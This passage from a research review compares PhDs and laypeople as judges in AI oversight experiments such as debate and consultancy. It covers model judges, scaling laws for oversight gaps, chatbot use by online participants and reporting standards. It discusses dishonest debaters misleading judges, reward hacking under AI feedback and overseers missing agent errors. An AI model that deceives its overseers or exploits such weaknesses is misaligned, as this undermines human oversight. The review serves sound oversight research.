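To make the models start out wrong as often as people did, the researchers also instructed them to hold either the true belief or the misconception. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4's starting score to 52%, but the model still didn't respond to the debate as people did. When assigned the misconception, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate, while people with the misconception improved from 20% to 44%. The model may have been role-playing, since the instructions told it to answer from the assigned point of view, though they also told it to change its mind if given strong reasons.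 Under the same instructions, by contrast, GPT-4o gained seven points overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten, both statistically significant.

An experimenter can therefore give a model the right starting score without giving it anything like a human misconception. A person who has never heard of Concorde can learn about it from the debate, but a model that has been told to doubt it already knows about it.

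### How weak the judge should be

Older experiments suggest that debate helps most when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four models as judges, all now well behind the best models. When the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, debate beat unaided judging for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, which gained nothing.

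On mathematics, logic and science questions where no text was hidden from the judge, Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than alone. GPT-3.5 did slightly better, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, did worse. Kenton and colleagues think that the weakest judge could not learn much from the arguments, and that debate could not help the strongest because the debaters were no more capable than it was. They also suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, which would make judging a debate an unfamiliar task and hold models back for a reason that doesn't apply to people.

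Like humans, these model judges were just as convinced by the adviser in open consultancy when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made them much better at detecting wrong answers, but somewhat less accurate when the adviser was right.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model the gap between overseer and system mathematically using Elo ratings. In chess, which uses the same ratings, a player 400 points behind an opponent expects to score about 9%. A player's rating in an oversight game rises linearly with general ability, except at the low end, where the player is too weak for extra ability to help, and at the high end, where the task is already so easy that extra ability adds nothing.

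Replacing laypeople with PhDs could greatly improve oversight if the two groups fall on the sloping part of the line, but do nothing if both are on the same plateau. The effect of the gap also varies by task. When the system is 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in a debate game but 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, including one about hidden flaws in code. These estimates are for AI overseers, so a researcher would have to place laypeople and PhDs on the same scale before applying them to people.

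The strength of the judge can also change which version of debate looks best. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the rating that people do in RLHF. It weakened a model judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to under fifty words. This judge did better when a second debater replied to the opening argument, and better again when the first debater answered back. That third turn made no difference for the normal judge. But the weakened judge kept all its knowledge, so it was more like a person in a hurry than a person from outside the field.

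Model judges, like Khan and colleagues' annotators, seem to differ from one another more in consultancy than in debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, changing the model judge's size and instructions moved its debate score by at most 0.014 in either direction on a 0-to-1 scale, but moved its consultancy score noticeably. The two COVID-19 pools showed the same pattern.

### Prior belief and education

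None of the three human studies included a comparison group of PhDs, and they provide almost no evidence about whether education affects accuracy. Rahman and colleagues recorded participants' education and used it for the model's role-playing, but their analysis of human accuracy adjusts for experience with AI and for politics or place of residence, but not for education. Liu and colleagues asked for each person's highest qualification but did not include it among the four kinds of expertise they compared with accuracy. Carro and colleagues did not select participants by education.

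The evidence on prior beliefs is better, and it shows that their effect depends on how closely they are tied to the question. In the debate sessions, views about the origin of COVID-19 and the value of vaccines made about a two-point difference in accuracy, both before and after the debate. Misconceptions about whether a technology exists made a difference of 42 points before the debate and 26 after it, because they implied an answer to the question. Even after a debate, people who started with such a misconception were right less than half the time.

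A doctorate in another field would protect against some of these misconceptions. Most physicists know that planets orbit other stars, but a physicist may not know whether biologists can make embryo models without sperm or eggs. If PhDs judged such debates more accurately than laypeople, it might be because fewer of them started with the wrong answer. Comparing PhDs and laypeople who gave the same answer before the debate would help separate that advantage from any skill at weighing the arguments.

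## Which pool should a study use, and what should it report?

PhDs from other fields suit experiments in which judges must follow a technical argument, while laypeople suit those that need hundreds of judges. Nobody has yet given both pools the same debates, so the choice depends on argument as much as evidence. Whichever pool they use, researchers should report the judges' backgrounds, their unaided accuracy and the tools they could use, because many online participants are graduates, many are very experienced at taking part in studies, and some use chatbots.

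### The case for PhDs

An AI company will probably ask trained staff to check its most advanced systems, and PhDs resemble those staff more than strangers recruited online do. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives a reason to test such people. Most social scientists avoid interfering with their participants because they want results that hold for ordinary people in everyday life. Irving and Askell consider oversight closer to engineering. Developers can choose their judges, train them and drop those who do badly, so they need to know how well good judges can do.

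A PhD's mistakes are also easier to interpret. If a chemist gets a genetics question wrong after half an hour of searching, the question probably requires knowledge that is hard to pick up quickly, since the chemist is unlikely to have failed through impatience or poor reading. The question should therefore stay hard for other outsiders too, at least if they have no chatbot.

Hiring PhDs is expensive. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very advanced system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions. If ten million of those were debates that took 15 minutes each to judge, the work would take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 full-time jobs for a year. At $100 an hour, that is $250 million. The largest AI companies could pay that, but a university group has to pay PhDs the same rate from a far smaller budget. It will end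 up with a small pool, so its study can detect only large effects.

PhDs are also partly informed, and what they already know can make a protocol look better than it is.

PhDs from other fields also resemble real overseers less than it first seems. A company would ask a geneticist, not a chemist, to check a model's work in genetics. In an experiment, the chemist stands in for a geneticist facing a model that knows more genetics than any person does. But the geneticist would know the vocabulary and notice a surprising claim, and the chemist may not.

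Even well-chosen overseers can fail for reasons unrelated to expertise. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise an AI agent that uses a web browser. All 12 were familiar with such agents, and each supervised three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, 16 ended in a wrong result. The task that went wrong most often, in 10 of 12 attempts, was working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, which does not require a doctorate. The agent's logs were long and repetitive, and the participants missed small errors in them. In a later test with another 12 people, a new interface helped participants find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and they were more confident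 when they missed an error. An experiment that recruits skilled people but gives them one tidy question at a time may therefore overestimate how well they would do at work.

### The case for laypeople

Laypeople usually start further behind the experts, which leaves a protocol more room to help. They are also easy to recruit. In July 2026, a team studying chatbot use recruited 2,500 people through Prolific on a single day. With samples that large, researchers can put different people in every condition and still detect modest effects.

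There is also a theoretical argument for using weak judges. Irving and Askell suggest that debate may amplify whatever abilities and biases the judge already has. A strong judge can follow an argument they could not have come up with and correct a bias once somebody points it out, but a weak judge may reward the debater who appeals to their bias. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability.

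If that is right, success with laypeople is more informative than success with PhDs. Debate that works for laypeople should also work for more able judges, whereas success with PhDs leaves open whether laypeople are above the threshold. Failure is more worrying with PhDs than with laypeople.

Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition and warn that it could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. Stronger judges can also gain less from debate, even if they follow it at least as well as weaker judges, because they start with fewer mistakes to correct.

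The main objection to laypeople is that their failures are ambiguous. A judge may pick the wrong side because the argument was too technical, because they misread the question, or because they wanted to finish. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between experts at OpenAI about whether two classes of computational problem are probably the same. The lay judge chose the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater did not realise this and so never corrected the simple mistake. In a second debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and several others who read the transcript identified the honest debater. Two debates prove little, but someone who saw only the first might have blamed the debate method for the judge's misunderstanding.

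Researchers can partly separate these explanations by including control debates that require only careful reading, such as one in which the dishonest debater contradicts an earlier statement in plain English. Laypeople who do well on these but badly on the technical debates probably lack knowledge, while those who do badly on both may not be reading. Offering a larger bonus to a randomly chosen half of the judges would show how much of the problem is due to low effort.

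### When the model outperforms the experts

Sandwiching needs somebody who can check the model's work, and models have overtaken individual experts on some of the tasks that researchers use. *FindTheFlaws* includes a test in which models and a clinician marked worked answers to medical exam questions as correct or flawed. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both approving flawed answers and rejecting correct ones. The clinician scored 0.55 and the best model 0.94. Of the 222 answers, 62 were correct, so someone who approved everything would have scored

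$$\frac{2 \times 62}{2 \times 62 + 160} \approx 0.44.$$

The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are stronger.

In an oversight experiment with such a model, the clinician would be the non-expert. This is a good reason to recruit specialists as judges in their own field, since they are the people a hospital would ask. But clinicians who cannot reliably spot the model's mistakes also cannot supply the answer key for the study.

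A panel of experts can supply the answer key, as several clinicians did for the medical questions. On a separate set of arguments about surgery, where the task was to mark individual sentences, a majority vote of three clinicians scored 0.940 and the best model scored 0.936. Panels can stay ahead of models for longer than individual experts can, but models may soon pass them too.

Another option is to use questions that researchers can settle without an expert's opinion, for instance by running a program on test cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with consultancy only in what it calls verifiable domains. Experts can also plant an error in a correct solution, so that they know where it is even if they would have missed it in somebody else's work. *FindTheFlaws* concedes that planted errors may differ from those a deceptive model would make.

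All of these methods favour questions with a definite answer. But oversight matters most where no such answer exists because, as Irving and Askell point out, developers with a source of truth would train their models on it directly.

The usual measure of success also breaks down. Suppose that laypeople rise from 40% to 75% with a model's help on questions where experts score 65%. They have recovered

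$$\frac{75-40}{65-40} = 140\%$$

of the gap, perhaps just by accepting what the model told them. Measured against a perfect answer key, they have recovered 35 of a possible 60 points, or 58%. Researchers should use the second figure when experts are no longer the ceiling, and give the model's own accuracy next to it.

### Are online participants still laypeople?

Many lay judges are well educated, as most of Recchia and colleagues' freelancers were, and some judge AI output regularly, like Xu and colleagues' experienced fact checkers. A physics graduate is a layperson on contract law but not on optics, so researchers have to compare each judge's background with each question.

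Online participants can also be experienced at taking part in studies. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the Prolific records of 408 people, which covered 712,930 tasks over about three years, an average of roughly 1,750 per person. The researchers deliberately recruited experienced participants, so this is not the average for Prolific as a whole. Still, people who have done that many studies have probably seen the bat-and-ball question and most of the usual attention checks.

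Some online participants misrepresent who they are. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks where people trade tips on getting into paid surveys, as well as posts offering Mechanical Turk worker identities for sale. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who knew little or no English. Such a person would do badly as a debate judge, which might lead a researcher to conclude that laypeople cannot follow debates.

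### How many use chatbots

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific and estimated that about a third did. Summarising abstracts is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so these first estimates don't apply to every kind of study.

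Two years later, the concern shifted to programs that could take part in studies on their own. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that could complete surveys and argued that a coherent answer no longer shows that a human gave it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform for months. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

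Surveys of real platforms have found few such programs so far. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the tool, which Westwood notes outsiders cannot test. Many of the flagged responses probably came from older, cruder software, because they were poor, whereas chatbots did better than people on the same survey.

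In oversight experiments, the more likely problem is a person who secretly asks a chatbot. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy and recorded their typing and pasting. They estimated that fewer than 10% of Prolific participants used a chatbot for a written answer, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases, but detection errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

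Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence. Their 408 participants, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, donated their chat histories, and the researchers matched these to the times of their Prolific tasks. About 68% had used ChatGPT to help with at least one task, but it had contributed to only 1% of all tasks, and 5% of the participants accounted for 64% of that use. The true rate of chatbot use could be higher, because three quarters of the participants also used other chatbots whose records the researchers did not have. It could be lower across Prolific in general, where many people use ChatGPT less often.

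One per cent is an average over all kinds of research, including opinion surveys, where a chatbot is of little use. Participants were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks. Use may therefore be higher in an experiment that pays people well to spend 20 minutes on a hard science question, especially since the question has a right answer worth looking up.

The effect on the results depends on how common this is. Suppose that experts score 90% on two-option questions, that judges score 75% with a protocol's help, and that unaided judges can only guess. The protocol then recovers 62.5% of the gap. If 1% of the unaided answers secretly come from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the figure barely changes, to 62.1%. If a third of them do, unaided accuracy rises to 65%, and the same protocol appears to recover only

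$$\frac{75-65}{90-65} = 40\%.$$

Asking people not to use AI helps. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, they found no sign of chatbot use among 50 participants. In the 2023 experiment on Prolific, a direct request combined with showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. Blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of the answers that Xu and Malkin got on Mechanical Turk, and Veselovsky and colleagues point out that it also removes one of the best clues to who used a chatbot. But pasting doesn't prove that someone used one. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) gives the example of a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, and some may have had innocent reasons.

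A judge's verdict is usually a single click, which leaves no typing to examine. About half of the assisted tasks that Sehgal and colleagues identified involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's own detector does not cover. Asking judges to type a sentence or two explaining each verdict would give researchers something to check.

None of this is a reason to prefer PhDs, because a PhD working at home can use a chatbot as easily as anyone else. The same checks should apply to both pools.

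### Selecting and training judges

Researchers can select or train judges from either pool. In Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, some amateurs outperformed their peers year after year, and Irving and Askell hoped that a similar effort could find, train or assemble "superjudges". They stress that knowing a subject is different from judging arguments about it, and that skill at judging might carry over to new subjects even where knowledge does not. Researchers could test this by selecting judges who do well on debates about law, for example, and then measuring their accuracy on debates about chemistry.

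*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes a large trial of selecting people by their work in academic peer review. The team was looking for new reviewers for the 2020 ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They invited students and recent graduates, mostly from five American universities, to review one of 19 unpublished papers, and 134 did so. The team and many of the papers' authors then read the reviews without knowing the reviewers' publication records. They picked the 52 strongest reviewers, who joined the conference as reviewers with a senior researcher to answer their questions.

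Only 12% of those 52 would have met the conference's requirements for volunteers, which were two papers at leading venues and some reviewing experience. The figure for all 134 was 13%, so the trial did not simply select the people with the best credentials. Senior reviewers, who did not know which reviewers were novices, gave the novices' reviews an average of 2.26 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.08 for the conference's other reviewers. The novices rated their own expertise lower than the other reviewers rated theirs, but were about equally confident.

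Some of that advantage probably came from better conditions. The novices reviewed three papers each, while the others averaged 5.4, and their papers matched their interests more closely. Most were also reviewing for a big conference for the first time and may have tried harder. Their reviews were two thirds longer, which may have impressed the raters. Because all 52 novices were both selected and mentored, Stelmakh and colleagues could not separate the effect of selection from that of mentoring.

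The novices were also students of machine learning, so they resembled junior specialists more than laypeople. The ratings measured how good a review seemed to a senior colleague, and there was no answer key for checking whether the review's verdict on the paper was right. The experiment supports choosing judges by a sample of their work rather than by their credentials, but it doesn't show how well laypeople would do under the same procedure.

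Selecting judges can also introduce bias. Without an answer key, researchers may keep the judges who agree most with the others, as Khan and colleagues did. That worked well for their stories. But if 70% of applicants share a misconception about a topic, the filter will drop the people who know better, because they disagree with most of the others. Irving and Askell therefore want researchers to test any filter on questions with known answers before relying on it elsewhere.

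Selection also changes whom a result applies to. Rahman and colleagues kept roughly the most suitable tenth of applicants. A result from such a group shows what selected laypeople can do, which may be what a company wants to know, but it is a poor guide to what the public can do.

### Right for the right reason

A judge can reject a flawed solution without finding the flaw. Suppose two pools each judge equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions. Laypeople reject 70% of the flawed solutions and 40% of the correct ones. PhDs are more suspicious and reject 90% of the flawed solutions and 60% of the correct ones. Both pools are right 65% of the time.

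Now assume that judges who find no real flaw reject a solution at the same rate whether it is correct or flawed. If *d* is the share of flawed solutions in which they find the real flaw, then

$$\text{laypeople: } 0.7 = d + 0.4(1-d), \text{ so } d = 0.50;$$
$$\text{PhDs: } 0.9 = d + 0.6(1-d), \text{ so } d = 0.75.$$

On that assumption, the PhDs find the flaw 1.5 times as often as the laypeople, even though the two pools are equally accurate. The difference matters because a hunch that works on easy mistakes may not work on subtle ones.

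*FindTheFlaws* lets researchers measure this directly. Its five datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics, programming, and a mix of law, surgery and Lojban. Most of the flawed solutions come with a note locating or describing the error. In the paper's tests, models first classified each solution as flawed or not, then had to identify the error. On the GPQA solutions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at the first task but worse at the second.

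The same test would work for people. A judge who rejects a solution would mark the first step they think is wrong, and the researchers would compare that step with the one the specialist marked. In a debate, the judge may copy the step that the winning debater attacked, so the researchers should also record whether that debater had found the real error. They could then tell whether debate helps judges because the honest side exposes real mistakes or because it happens to be more persuasive.

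The hardest cases are arguments that reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In one set of arguments that correctly state whether a program works but give a faulty explanation, the best model identified the fault 40% of the time and human experts 26%. These cases are hard partly because experts often disagree about the main fault, so a study should report a judge's score alongside that of a second specialist who marks the same solutions.

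### What to report

Reports of human performance often leave out basic facts. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for AI models that interpret images. Of the 49 that compared the models with people, only one stated a time limit.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how they recruited participants, how many took part, what qualifications those participants had and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to describe any differences between the human and model versions of the test. The standard covers people who take the same test as a model. When people supervise the model instead, readers also need to know how the researchers chose and prepared them.

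| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Each judge's degrees, fields and relevant work | A chemist is close to a biochemistry question and far from one about contract law, and a "layperson" may be a nurse. |
| Screening tests, pass marks and the scores of everyone who applied | Readers can see how selective the study was, and other teams can recruit a similar pool. |
| Unaided accuracy on the same questions | The gap depends on it, and scores from another study may reflect different questions or tools. |
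| Tools allowed, and checks for chatbot use | A judge who can consult a chatbot is not unaided. |
| The time limit and the time judges actually took | Three minutes and half an hour test different skills, and very short times suggest guessing. |
| Hourly pay and bonuses | Pay affects effort, and better-paid tasks may attract more chatbot use. |
| Practice, instruction and feedback | After a hundred debates, a recruit no longer resembles a new participant. |
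| Everyone excluded, with reasons, and the results with them included | Leaving out one strong participant can shift a small group's average, as it did for Bowman and colleagues. |

Publishing one row of data per verdict, with an anonymous code for the judge and the question, would let others check most of this and compare judges from different fields in ways the original team had not thought of.

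### Crossing two pools with two protocols

The most useful next experiment would give PhDs from other fields and laypeople the same questions under two protocols that don't reward a judge for believing everything, such as debate and consultancy.

The result to look for is an interaction, meaning that the benefit of debate over consultancy differs between the pools. If *A* is accuracy, it equals

$$I = (A_{\text{lay, debate}} - A_{\text{lay, consultancy}}) - (A_{\text{PhD, debate}} - A_{\text{PhD, consultancy}}).$$

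If *I* is close to zero, researchers can compare these protocols on laypeople and expect a similar difference among PhDs, even if the PhDs are much more accurate overall. That would save a great deal of money. It would also fit Irving and Askell's view that findings about which version of debate works better may carry over to future systems more reliably than findings about judges' accuracy. If *I* is large, a protocol's benefit depends on who judges, and a study with one pool cannot replace a study with another. For example, Carro and colleagues found that debates helped people but did not help most of the weaker models they tested.

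To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction, a study needs about 660 independent verdicts in each of the four groups, or about 2,600 in total, if accuracy is around 70%. Detecting a 10-point benefit of debate averaged over both pools would take a quarter as many. Half of the 2,600 verdicts would have to come from PhDs. If each PhD gave 20, the study would need at least 66 PhDs, and more in practice because verdicts from one person are not independent.

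Careful design can reduce that number. Every question should appear under both protocols and in both pools, since Recchia and colleagues found that questions varied more than people did. Each judge should also use both protocols, on different questions and in random order, so that practice does not favour one protocol, as it may have in the COVID-19 study.

Researchers should choose the scale for comparing the two pools' gains before they see the data, because the choice can change which pool appears to gain more. Suppose debate raises laypeople's accuracy from 55% to 70% and PhDs' from 80% to 90%. Laypeople gain more in percentage points (15 against 10), but PhDs gain more in the odds of a correct verdict, which rise by a factor of 2.25 for PhDs and 1.9 for laypeople.

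Showing both pools the same finished transcripts would isolate the effect of the judges, but the judges couldn't ask what a term means, which would probably hurt laypeople more. Live debaters would also adapt to their audience, and one trained to persuade PhDs might use different arguments from one trained to persuade the public. A second round with live debaters would show whether the interaction changes when each pool can ask its own questions.
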